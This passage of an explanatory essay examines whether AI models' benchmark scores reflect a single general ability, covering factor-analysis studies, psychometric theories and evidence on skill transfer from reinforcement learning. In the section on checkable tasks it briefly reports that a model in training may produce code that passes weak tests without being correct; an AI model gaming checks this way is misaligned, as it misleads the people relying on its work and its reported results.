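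The equation assumes that one number per model is enough, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true. The evidence for premise 2 therefore comes from the size of the index's prediction errors, which would be large if the premise were badly wrong, and not from the existence of the index. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the exceptions show a pattern by company. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

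Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 might have a mathematics score of 160, which means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we'd expect of a model with a general score of 160. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

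### How much one factor accounts for

The first studies disagreed on whether there was a single main factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) examined models mostly from the GPT-3 generation and found three factors, interpreted as comprehension, text prediction and reasoning. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used models from a public repository, after removing near-duplicates, and found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

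In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) mainly studied models trained only to predict text. Within each family of models, the first component of benchmark scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They also used the components of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent. They call these relationships observational scaling laws because they found them by comparing existing models instead of training new ones.

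More recent studies have used newer models or many more tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took their scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran every model themselves on more than 100,000 questions, but left reasoning models out of their main analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers leading models at a single point in time.

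| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors, at 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor at 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | first component at nearly 80%, first three at about 97% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | one factor at 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | one factor at almost 70%, up to three larger than chance |
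| *One Capability or Many?* | leading models | 12 | first component at 79%, no other larger than chance |

Most of these shares are well above the 40 to 50% typical of people, but that doesn't show that models' abilities are more unified than ours. Ilić and Gignac point out that AI models can take far longer tests than people without getting tired, so the models' scores contain less random error and correlate more strongly. The average correlation was 0.73 across all 12 of their tests, but 0.63 among the six shortest. Their tests were also narrow. Most came from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and none measured spatial ability, a standard part of human intelligence tests.

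Krumdick and colleagues showed how much scores have in common by predicting a model's scores on 112 tasks it had not attempted. They used only its answers to 16 other questions, chosen to be as informative as possible, and other models' scores on the 112 tasks. The average error was less than 7 percentage points. Because the method needs other models' scores, it could not have predicted results on an entirely new test. Its predictions were more accurate when it allowed for several abilities rather than only one.

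### The second component

The common factor explains less of the variance when the tests are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, which include tests of video understanding, computer use and game playing as well as exams. The first component accounts for about half the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, with the twelve largest between 0.19 and 0.30, so it is roughly a broad average of the scores.

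The second component is only borderline when checked against random data, but its weights follow a recognisable pattern. They are positive for the agent tests The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, and OSWorld (0.35), which involves operating a computer. They are negative for the video test VideoMME (−0.35), the visual test VPCT (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model therefore scores high if it is better at agent tasks than its general level would suggest, and worse at vision and hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

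Pure noise would be unlikely to sort the models by company like this. But successive models from one company resemble each other, so five Claude models provide much less evidence than five independent models would. Epoch AI also estimated each missing score in its table from the five most similar models, which may have made similar models look even more alike.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) counts dimensions differently. Using 84 models and 133 benchmarks, it hides some of the known scores and tests how many dimensions best predict them. Two works best, which is still very few for 133 benchmarks. The first dimension runs from small or old models up to the leading ones, while the second separates benchmarks by subject and doesn't rank the models by capability.

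### Whether reasoning models have weakened the factor

Krakauer divided models into four periods and analysed each separately, using the same four benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming. From March 2023 to March 2024, when most companies were training larger models in much the same way, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance. Its share fell to 80% over the next six months, then to 64% after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension was emerging, ranging from searching deeply for an answer to recalling a wide range of facts.

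The 64% comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis. In Krakauer's shuffled data for seven models and four benchmarks, random data exceed 2.56 out of 4, or 64%, 5% of the time. With only four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. So the last period alone can't show that there is even one factor, let alone a second.

The earlier fall has better support. When Krakauer added a fifth benchmark, of graduate-level science questions, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, with seven models in each. In both periods, though, only the first factor passed the check against random data. If we pool all the models released up to a given date instead of separating the periods, the first component's share on the four original benchmarks stays above 90%, but the early models then dominate the result.

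Krakauer also tested whether the common factor exists only because newer models are better at everything. For 19 models on the five benchmarks, he calculated how far each score was above or below the score predicted from the model's release date. The first component of these differences still accounted for 77% of the variance, compared with 90% before the adjustment. Models that did unusually well for their release date on one benchmark tended to do well for their date on the others too. This is stronger evidence for premise 2 than the raw correlations.

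His evidence for trade-offs between abilities is weaker. After subtracting the common factor from the five benchmarks, he found that the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, averaging −0.24, and inferred that models gain some abilities partly at the expense of others. But the subtraction alone would produce almost the same number. The benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the factor, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. Two pairs that kept a clear positive correlation are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

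*The Evaluation Blind Spot*, which looks for further dimensions among strong models, uses a measure called effective dimensionality,

(λ₁ + … + λ_K)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_K²)

where λ₁ to λ_K are the variances of the components. It equals 1 if one component has all the variance and K if they all have the same amount. For 49 leading models on 31 benchmarks, ranging from coding to writing, *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) reports a value of 7.12. It follows that the first component can account for at most 37% of the variance, since any larger share would by itself push the value below 7.12. This is about half of what most studies of narrower test sets have found. The measure makes no allowance for chance, so some of the seven dimensions may be noise, but 37% is low enough to suggest that a single number describes the differences among the best models much less well than it describes the gap between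 weak and strong ones.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Some of the disagreement comes from which models each study includes. If a table contains both tiny and enormous models, the difference in size outweighs all other differences. Burnell and colleagues included some models with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) and some without. The tuned models tended to be better at reasoning tasks but worse at predicting raw text, so scores on the two kinds of task diverged. Ruan and colleagues excluded tuned models from their main analysis, which removed this source of variation.

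The choice of tests matters just as much. Burnell and colleagues could find a text-prediction factor only because they had tests of text prediction. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models versions of three psychological tests, and the models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one of the tests, which used picture puzzles of the kind psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning in people. Ten models is a small sample, but a table of scores that included many such puzzles would probably have a weaker common factor.

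Burnell and colleagues' finding that capabilities are "not monolithic" is compatible with a fairly strong general factor. They rotated their three factors and allowed them to correlate, and the correlations were 0.51, 0.43 and 0.22. If we apply principal component analysis to the three factors, the first component accounts for about 60% of their variance. Their three-factor model also fitted the data poorly, as they expected with only 29 language models.

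*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used a far larger sample of 4,395 models, scored on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. Parallel analysis indicated five factors. Random correlations are close to zero in a sample this large, so even small factors pass the check. The number of factors a study finds therefore depends partly on how many models it includes.

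In a standard analysis of the raw scores, one of these five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Kearns argues that this factor is mainly a proxy for model size. Larger models tended to score higher on it, and adjusting for size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as in people. Kearns then built a model that included size explicitly and converted the scores to log-odds, the ln(s/(1 − s)) used in the ECI example, with an allowance for guessing. The dominant factor disappeared, and three main factors remained, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%.

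However, size doesn't seem to have split the factor. Kearns also converted the scores without including size, and the three main factors came out at 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The conversion stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale, which was apparently enough to turn one dominant factor into several. But in *One Capability or Many?*, converting the scores to log-odds increased the first component's share.

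The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who study how to evaluate AI, thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool. It works for people because human abilities have a stable structure and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. AI models change every few months, and the benchmarks cover only part of what minds can do. Factor analysis also relies on differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that every model in a generation has or that every model lacks. This seriously limits the argument about superintelligence. If no current model can run a company for ten years, for example, we can't infer from the common factor in today's scores, however strong, whether that ability will rise with the others.

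The team instead defines the abilities in advance. It has written scales for 18 of them, including attention, comprehension and several kinds of knowledge, and rates how much of each a test question demands. A profile then records how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. To test the profiles, the team predicted which questions 15 models would get right on tasks they had not seen. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method assigned the first a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model.

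Writing 18 scales doesn't show that there are 18 independent abilities, though. If models that score high on one scale tend to score high on the rest, the 18 scores will have a common factor of their own. Models could also have only one to three underlying capabilities and still have uneven abilities, although the ADeLe Team considers these beliefs inconsistent. A common factor concerns differences between models, whereas unevenness is usually a comparison with people. If every model were very good at algebra and poor at reading clocks, and the better models were somewhat better at both, a single number could rank them all perfectly even if the best of them still couldn't read a clock.

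## Why scores rise together: one ability or many separate investments

A common factor can rank AI models well without being an ability. Premise 3 is that it is an ability, and that it would also help the models with tasks nobody has tested. Factor analysis can't establish this, because several different causes could produce the same correlations. Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor in language models but declined to call it "artificial general intelligence", partly because they would expect true general intelligence to show up in spatial tests as well as verbal ones.

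Psychologists have the same problem with human intelligence. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) contrast temperature with an economic index. If we read a set of mediocre thermometers in many places, factor analysis will find a single factor, temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many figures that move together, but companies don't prosper because their index is high. If the common factor in benchmark scores is like temperature, a model with more of it should do better on a new test, but we can't count on that if the factor is like an economic index.

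### Deep and contingent worlds

In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI described two worlds that could each have produced the benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one ability governs how well models do on tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise this ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes completely different work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities.

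Burnham thinks the scores would look much the same whether they reflect one general ability or separate investments in many, but he leans slightly towards separate investments. He does so because Anthropic concentrated on making its Claude models good at programming as agents, and they did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics, a pattern he calls "Claudiness". He regards this as weak evidence. If a later Claude caught up in mathematics, the scores alone wouldn't show whether Anthropic had worked on mathematics or the model had improved at it without specific work.

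He finds it more telling that developers spend heavily on specialised data, such as practice environments for particular industries. That would be an odd use of money if raising one ability improved everything. But Burnham points out that the practice could also be making the models better at other things. Even in a deep world, developers might buy specialised data because it's the quickest way to please a particular group of customers.

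### Three explanations from psychology

Spearman's evidence for a single general intelligence was a pattern in the correlations between tests. If we put the correlations in a table, with the tests in the right order, they shrink steadily along each row and down each column, and the columns are proportional to one another. Spearman argued that only a general factor would produce this pattern.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced nearly the same pattern with dice. He invented ten "tests", each scored by adding up a particular set of dice, and let some dice count towards several tests. No die counted towards more than five of the ten, so there was nothing like a general factor. If two tests use n₁ and n₂ dice and have s of them in common, their correlation is

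s / √(n₁n₂)

For example, one test used 20 dice, another used 21, and five dice counted towards both, so the correlation was 5/√420, or about 0.24. Thomson and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary schoolboys. The scores passed Spearman's check for a general factor. Thomson calculated that researchers would need more than a thousand boys before they could begin to distinguish his dice from a similar set with a real general factor.

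He had carefully planned the overlaps between tests, but that doesn't weaken his argument, since he only needed to show that Spearman's check couldn't detect them. He also warned readers against concluding that general ability doesn't exist, because the correlations didn't settle the question. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's theory with Spearman's and also finds the two statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

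In an AI model, the dice would be small skills such as reading a question closely, recalling a fact or keeping track of a long calculation. A programming test and a law exam would use different but overlapping sets of these skills. Training that improves one skill would then raise the score on every test that uses it. The model would do well on a new task to the extent that the task needs skills it already has.

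Overlapping skills alone could explain the correlations between AI benchmarks only if the overlap were very large. Suppose ten tests each use the same number of skills, each skill counts equally, the skills vary independently, and each is used in five of the ten tests. A skill used in one test is then used in four of the other nine, so the average correlation is 4/9, or 0.44. To reach 0.73, Epoch AI's median correlation for pairs of benchmarks, a typical skill would have to be used in seven or eight of the ten. If overlap were the whole explanation, we'd expect such widely used skills to help considerably on new tasks too.

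Van der Maas and colleagues describe a third possibility, called mutualism, in which separate skills help each other grow. A child's vocabulary helps with reasoning, for example, and reasoning helps the child learn more words. They borrow an equation that ecologists use for species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of skill i, aᵢ determines how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from skill j. The sum covers all the other skills. Once growth stops, the equation reduces to

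xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so each skill ends up at its own limit plus the help from the others.

Suppose both values of M are 0.5 for two skills, mathematics and programming. If their limits vary independently and by the same amount from model to model, the skills have a correlation of 0.8. Training that raises the limit for mathematics by 3 points raises mathematics itself by 4 points and programming by 2, even though neither skill depends on a general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues note that if all the M values are equal, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a single factor that affects every test equally.

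All three theories have problems when applied to people. After a century of research, psychologists still don't agree on what Spearman's general factor is. Critics of Thomson's theory point out that brain damage often impairs one ability and spares the rest, and that some closely related tests correlate only modestly. A critic of mutualism argues that the general factor is already stable at age three, before the skills have had much time to strengthen one another, although van der Maas disputes the argument's premise. AI developers can investigate the question more directly than psychologists, because they can alter what a model learns and see which scores change.

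Burnham's two worlds are extremes, and Thomson's theory and mutualism both fall between them, so evidence against a single ability doesn't show that developers have to invest in each skill separately.

### A common factor made of release dates

A strong common factor can arise even if the skills are unconnected. Suppose five teams each work on one test and share nothing, but all make steady progress. A model's score on each test is then its release date plus random noise with a variance of 1. We measure time in units that each add one point to every score.

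Among models released over several years, let the release dates have a variance of 9. Each score then has a variance of 10, and any two scores have 9 of it in common, so every correlation is 9/10 = 0.9. With five equally correlated tests, the first principal component accounts for

0.9 + (1 − 0.9)/5 = 92%

of the variance. Now take only models with similar release dates, so that the variance of the dates is 0.5. The correlation falls to 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, and the first component's share falls to

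1/3 + (2/3)/5 = 47%

An analyst who saw only the first set of models would report an extremely strong general factor, even though we put in only general progress over time.

Release date explains only part of the correlation between real scores. In the example, the correlations drop to zero if we subtract the effect of release date. When Krakauer made this adjustment to real scores, the average correlation was still 0.71. His common factor was also larger than expected by chance among seven models released within six months of each other.

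*One Capability or Many?* makes a similar adjustment, for release date, to the scores of 96 versions of recent models on 12 benchmarks. Release date explains about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for it reduces the main factor's share of the variance explained by three factors from 74.5% to 59.6%, but this factor is still the only one larger than expected by chance. The size of the reduction is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise.

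In the five-team example, release date is the best predictor of a score. It explains 90% of the variance in each test, while the other four scores together explain 88%. In the study's data, release date and scale explained about 46% of the variation in models' results on four benchmarks of professional and agent work, but the average of a model's other benchmark scores explained 77%. Models of the same age evidently differ in ways that affect many tests at once.

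Scores on different tests could rise together because of a general ability, or because some companies have the money to invest in each skill separately. Adjusting for release date doesn't rule out the second explanation, since a company that can afford five excellent teams will be ahead of its rivals on all five tests at any given date. The adjustment can also remove too much of the correlation, because newer models may score higher by having more of some general ability.

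### What else the models have in common

Release date is the easiest confound to adjust for because developers publish it. The others need different comparisons.

| Possible cause | How it makes scores rise together | Comparison that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | newer models benefit from progress on every test | models released within a few months of each other |
| Training text | developers use much the same web pages, and more text brings more of every subject | models of the same size trained on deliberately different text |
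| Architecture | nearly all the models use the same basic network design, so an improvement to it can help on many tests | different designs trained on the same text |
| Size and budget | richer companies train bigger models and also spend more on each skill | models of equal size and cost |
| Shared targets | developers work towards the same well-known tests | specialised models, and tests built after training |

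We can also compare models of different sizes from a single training recipe. They have the same text, architecture and targets, so any improvement must come from size and the compute that goes with it. Their scores would still correlate, because size now plays the role that release date played in the example. But if the larger models were better at everything, we'd know that developers hadn't needed to work on each skill separately. Ruan and colleagues found roughly this within families of text-prediction models, where the first component of the scores rose steadily with compute.

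Kearns studied size across many model families, so the results also reflect differences in training text and methods. Model size, measured by the number of adjustable values, explained 52% of the variation in scores on a set of puzzles about altering names for comic effect, but only 12% on a set about working out who is lying. Size clearly matters, but scores on the sets of puzzles still correlated moderately after the adjustment for size described earlier, so size doesn't explain everything the scores have in common.

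Specialised models offer a better test of whether scores rise together because developers target many subjects at once. If a single ability drives the scores, a model trained heavily on programming but not on biology would improve at biology too. The early Claude models come close to this case, but other companies were improving their models at the same time, and outsiders don't know how much Anthropic spent on each subject.

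Burnham proposes finding an unusual test that the models can't have seen in training and checking whether scores on it correlate with general capability. He mentions two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract more attention, which could make the common factor look weaker than it is.

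Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this with their psychological tests. In one, the model must find tokens hidden in boxes without needlessly searching the same box again. In another, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The third uses pattern puzzles, and a program generated new ones for the text version. As reported above, models' overall results correlated strongly with their standard benchmark scores, but their results on picture puzzles hardly did.

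The picture puzzles came from an existing dataset, so their low correlation isn't evidence about new tasks. With only ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The more reliable finding is that the models did worse with images than with text on all three tests. People showed no such weakness and found the pattern puzzles easier as pictures. Visual skill seems to be partly separate from the models' other skills, but the psychological tests are decades old and not unusual.

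### The tasks nobody targeted

The best evidence for the one-ability view comes from the early history of language models. Researchers used to build separate systems to translate, summarise, judge whether a review was positive, or decide whether one sentence followed from another. Kearns recounts that the transformer, the network design behind today's models, was first proposed in 2017 for machine translation. A year later, researchers suggested rephrasing many other language tasks as questions with written answers. By 2019, researchers had found that a larger model trained on internet text seemed to get better at all these tasks.

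These models soon overtook specialised systems on tasks their developers hadn't worked on separately. That couldn't happen in a strictly contingent world, where each ability needs its own work. One kind of training, predicting the next word, had improved many abilities together. The contrast with AlphaGo, which could only play Go, is hard to explain without some kind of general learning.

Developers hadn't targeted these tasks. However, millions of people had already written examples of many of them on the web, including translated pages, articles with summaries, and reviews with star ratings. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng attributes the models' generality to the breadth of this text. He also says that even after training on the whole public web, a model still has trouble adopting some writing styles that many editors could manage, or using simple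 websites reliably. Clicking through a website leaves little text for a model to learn from, so we'd expect this kind of gap if models mostly learn what their training text covers.

Broad practice may be how a general ability develops, in people as well as machines, so the early successes are compatible with the one-ability view. Thomson's theory also predicts these successes, because web text would train thousands of small skills at once and most written tasks would use some combination of them. The early record is therefore strong evidence against the contingent world in its pure form, but much weaker evidence that there's only one ability.

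### If investment slows

Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can cover in training. But if scores rise together because developers invest in each ability separately, he writes, "Every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for." Capabilities would then all keep improving only while companies could afford to work on all of them.

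Suppose a developer works on ten fields and loses half its budget. In the contingent world, it could keep five fields moving at full speed and let the other five stall, or it could slow all ten down. In the deep world, all ten would slow down however the developer divided the money, because all of it would go towards the same ability. If the developer cut all ten equally, the two worlds would look the same.

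Uneven cuts would be much more informative. If a developer stopped collecting data and building practice environments for medicine but kept improving its models at programming, its next models would still get better at medicine in the deep world, but not in the contingent world. Under Thomson's theory or mutualism, they would get better at medicine to the extent that it uses the same skills as programming or benefits from them, so they might improve at diagnosing from written notes but not at reading X-rays.

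## How far trained skills carry over to untrained tasks

Companies seldom stop training a model in one field and then publish what happened to its abilities there, but researchers can train small models on one kind of task and test them on others. If the common factor is an ability, as premise 3 says, practice on one task should often help with tasks that look unrelated. Most of the recent experiments use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls this the "de facto new major stage" in training language models (quoted in Willison, 2025).

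### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

The model practises in an "environment", which *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) defines as a dataset plus a function that scores the answers. Its mathematics environment has about 129,000 problems, from high-school exercises to competition questions, and scores answers 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. A typical round of training goes like this:

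1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, each time writing out its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program scores each final answer.
3. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the network to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The algorithm makes every step in the two correct attempts more likely, including any that didn't help, because a single final score can't distinguish the useful steps from the rest. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

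In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, training maximises

average of verify(y, y*) − β · D(π, π₀)

where y is the model's answer, y* is the correct answer, and verify is the score from the checking program. D measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, π, have moved from those of the original model, π₀. The constant β sets the size of the penalty for moving away.

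Models can learn to reason without being shown how. Karpathy notes that they start breaking problems into intermediate calculations and learn to go back and forth until they find an answer. These habits could help with almost any task, which is one reason to expect trained skills to carry over to untrained tasks.

Mathematics and code suit this method because a computer can check answers quickly. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses simple rules to compare mathematical answers with the correct ones and checks code by running it, but science questions with free-form answers need a second language model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Writing is even harder to check. *Apriel-Reasoner* includes tasks such as summarising a text under constraints that a program can verify. A program can count the words in a summary, but it can't easily tell whether the summary leaves out the main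 point.

Long projects are also a poor fit for this kind of training. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the AI company SSI, says in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it gets a score, and learns nothing until then. A business plan might take years to produce one score. The check can be wrong even in programming, where *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a model may find solutions that pass weak tests without being correct.

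### Training on one domain and testing on others

*REASONING GYM* (2025) trained a small open model on one category of puzzles at a time and tested it on categories it hadn't trained on. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) examine how training on mathematics affects other skills. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses Kimi K2.7 Code, a programming model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and has training and test tasks that are much more alike than those in the other papers.

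| Study | Model | Training | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *REASONING GYM* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | games | algebra | +21.8% |
| *REASONING GYM* | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | logic | problems about graphs | +9.1% |
| *Can One Domain Help Others?* | base and instruction-tuned models | mathematics | puzzles | up |
| *Can One Domain Help Others?* | base and instruction-tuned models | mathematics | coding | often down |
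| *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | Qwen3 and Gemma-3 | the same mathematics data | many other tasks | opposite directions in the two models |
| *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* | Kimi K2.7 Code | 1,700 coding tasks | six outside benchmarks | +4.7 to +20.0 points |

Training on games improved the model's algebra, which is odd because the model did poorly at the games. *REASONING GYM* suggests that games teach a model to satisfy constraints, which is also useful in algebra. The model could have learned this and still done poorly if the games were too hard for such a small model to win. But part of the reward was for putting answers in the required format, which the model learned first, so some of the gain may have little to do with games.

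The opposite shifts in Qwen3 and Gemma-3 are a bigger problem for premise 3. Both models trained on the same mathematics problems and got better at mathematics. If this had raised a general ability, both should have improved on other tasks too. Adding coding problems to Qwen3's training improved its coding, but the benefit did not extend to everything else.

The text that models first learn from may explain much of the difference. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, finds strong transfer among mathematics, code and science, and attributes it to the large amount of such material in that text. It describes models applying basic logic from school word problems to Olympiad mathematics and to GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. It also warns that training on harder problems can make a model much worse at similar but simpler ones, including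 basic programming exercises.

*Gym-V* (2026) measures transfer between six categories of visual tasks. For each category s, it adds up the improvements that training on s brings to every category t,

B(s) = Σ max(0, Δ(s→t))

where Δ(s→t) is the change in the score on t. Training on a category called "cognition" had the highest total, 33.1, while geometry had the lowest, 17.1, and made the model worse at some other tasks. The formula counts losses as zero, so a category that raised one score by 20 points and lowered four others by 10 would still get a total of 20. *Gym-V* attributes the worst losses to default strategies that work in the practice tasks but are wrong elsewhere. In games that took many turns, practice mostly helped with the same game.

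Kimi K2.7 Code went from completing 1 of the 20 multi-hour projects in the benchmark SWE-Marathon to completing 5, although none of its practice tasks were as long. Its training included 1,000 requests to change real software, with hidden tests to check that each change worked and didn't break anything else. With only 20 projects, the improvement could be luck, but the model also improved on the other five benchmarks.

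These results fit Thomson's theory of overlapping skills better than the theory of a single ability. Training helps most with similar tasks, sometimes helps with distant ones and sometimes makes performance worse. However, most of the models tested are small, and narrow training makes small models forget what they had learned. The leading companies train their models on many domains together, partly to avoid this, so those models may transfer skills better than the experiments suggest.

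### New abilities or greater reliability

A higher score after training doesn't necessarily mean that the model can do anything new. Imagine a benchmark where a model solves half of the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half. Its score with one attempt per problem is 5%. If training raises the 10% to 90% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 45%, nine times as high. But the original model could have solved nearly all the same problems if it had had 50 attempts at each, since

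1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Many researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has. The training algorithm can only strengthen behaviour that already occurs sometimes, and a penalty term discourages the model from moving far from where it started. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* concludes that in mathematics, code and science, the training mainly brings out and refines knowledge from the text the model first learned from, rather than producing new kinds of reasoning.

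*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides the best evidence for this. It trained small models either on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, or on ordinary chat requests, with a "reward model", a network that estimates how good an answer is. Chat practice improved mathematics and coding nearly as much as mathematics practice did. Chat requests contain little mathematics to learn, so both kinds of training probably helped the models use mathematics they already knew, though someone who holds the one-ability view could call the result remarkable transfer.

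Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On open-ended tasks, models that practised with a checking program stopped improving early, whatever requests they practised on. This matters for premise 5, because much of what a superintelligence would have to do is open-ended. But the training runs took only 20 to 27 hours on a single graphics processor, so we can't tell from them what happens after months of training on thousands of processors.

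Some gains on untrained tasks come partly from the model submitting usable answers more often, which is useful in practice but isn't an improvement in reasoning. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the original model failed to submit any answer in 2% to 13% of attempts across the transfer tests. After training, it always submitted one. It also produced fewer replies that the software couldn't interpret on five of the six tests, with the share falling from 27.6% to 7.8% on one of them.

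*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to theorems, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 13% to 65%. The training included none of the benchmark's problems or answer formats, and the paper attributes the rise to transfer. But 42 of the 52 points came during an earlier stage in which the model only imitated worked examples. The starting score also looks too low for a model as capable as Qwen3-4B is for its size, so I would not read the whole rise as new mathematical ability.

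Formatting can also lower scores. *Can One Domain Help Others?* reports that a base model trained on code picked up the rigid structure of the training data, which made its answers on other tasks harder for the scoring program to extract.

The distinction between reliability and ability matters less for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has about a 0.003% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. For a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance is about 37%. An observer would say that only the second model can do the task, even though both can do every step. Training can also build on its own results. After practising easier problems, a model may solve one time in a hundred a problem it had almost no chance of solving before, and the algorithm can then reinforce that success.

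### What spending on environments shows

Developers buy many of their environments from outside companies. Lambert reports that it's easy to find suppliers with more than $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue. He adds that researchers consider much of what they buy "crap", but that the leading developers still see a clear return on it.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) reads the market for training environments as a sign that skills transfer poorly. Suppliers sell environments for skills as specific as building financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to practice in advance with every program they might use. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, human-level AI isn't close.

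Patel considers two replies. The first is that developers only need these skills to build an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the problem of learning. He answers that an AI researcher doesn't need to make consultants' PowerPoint slides, so companies that buy such training must expect their models to keep generalising poorly. The second is that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. For example, a biologist may have to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could train a model for that, but not for every small task in every laboratory.

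Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputed this reading when Patel put it to him in early 2026. "The goal is not to teach the model every possible skill," he says in the interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*. He compares today's reinforcement learning environments with the text used to train early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and didn't generalise well to other kinds, but GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of the web. Amodei remembers giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude regression that nobody had taught it. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

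Amodei also says that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", but he gives no measurements. When he explains his remaining doubts about the next ten years, he mentions tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel objects that someone confident in generalisation wouldn't need to separate these tasks from the rest. Amodei replies that he is almost certain models will get there, and that the distinction only matters for the small chance that they don't.

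Sutskever is much less optimistic, and told Patel in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and one who does very well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. He also suspects that developers choose training environments to get good scores on public benchmarks at release. If so, scores could rise on many benchmarks while the models remained unreliable at ordinary work.

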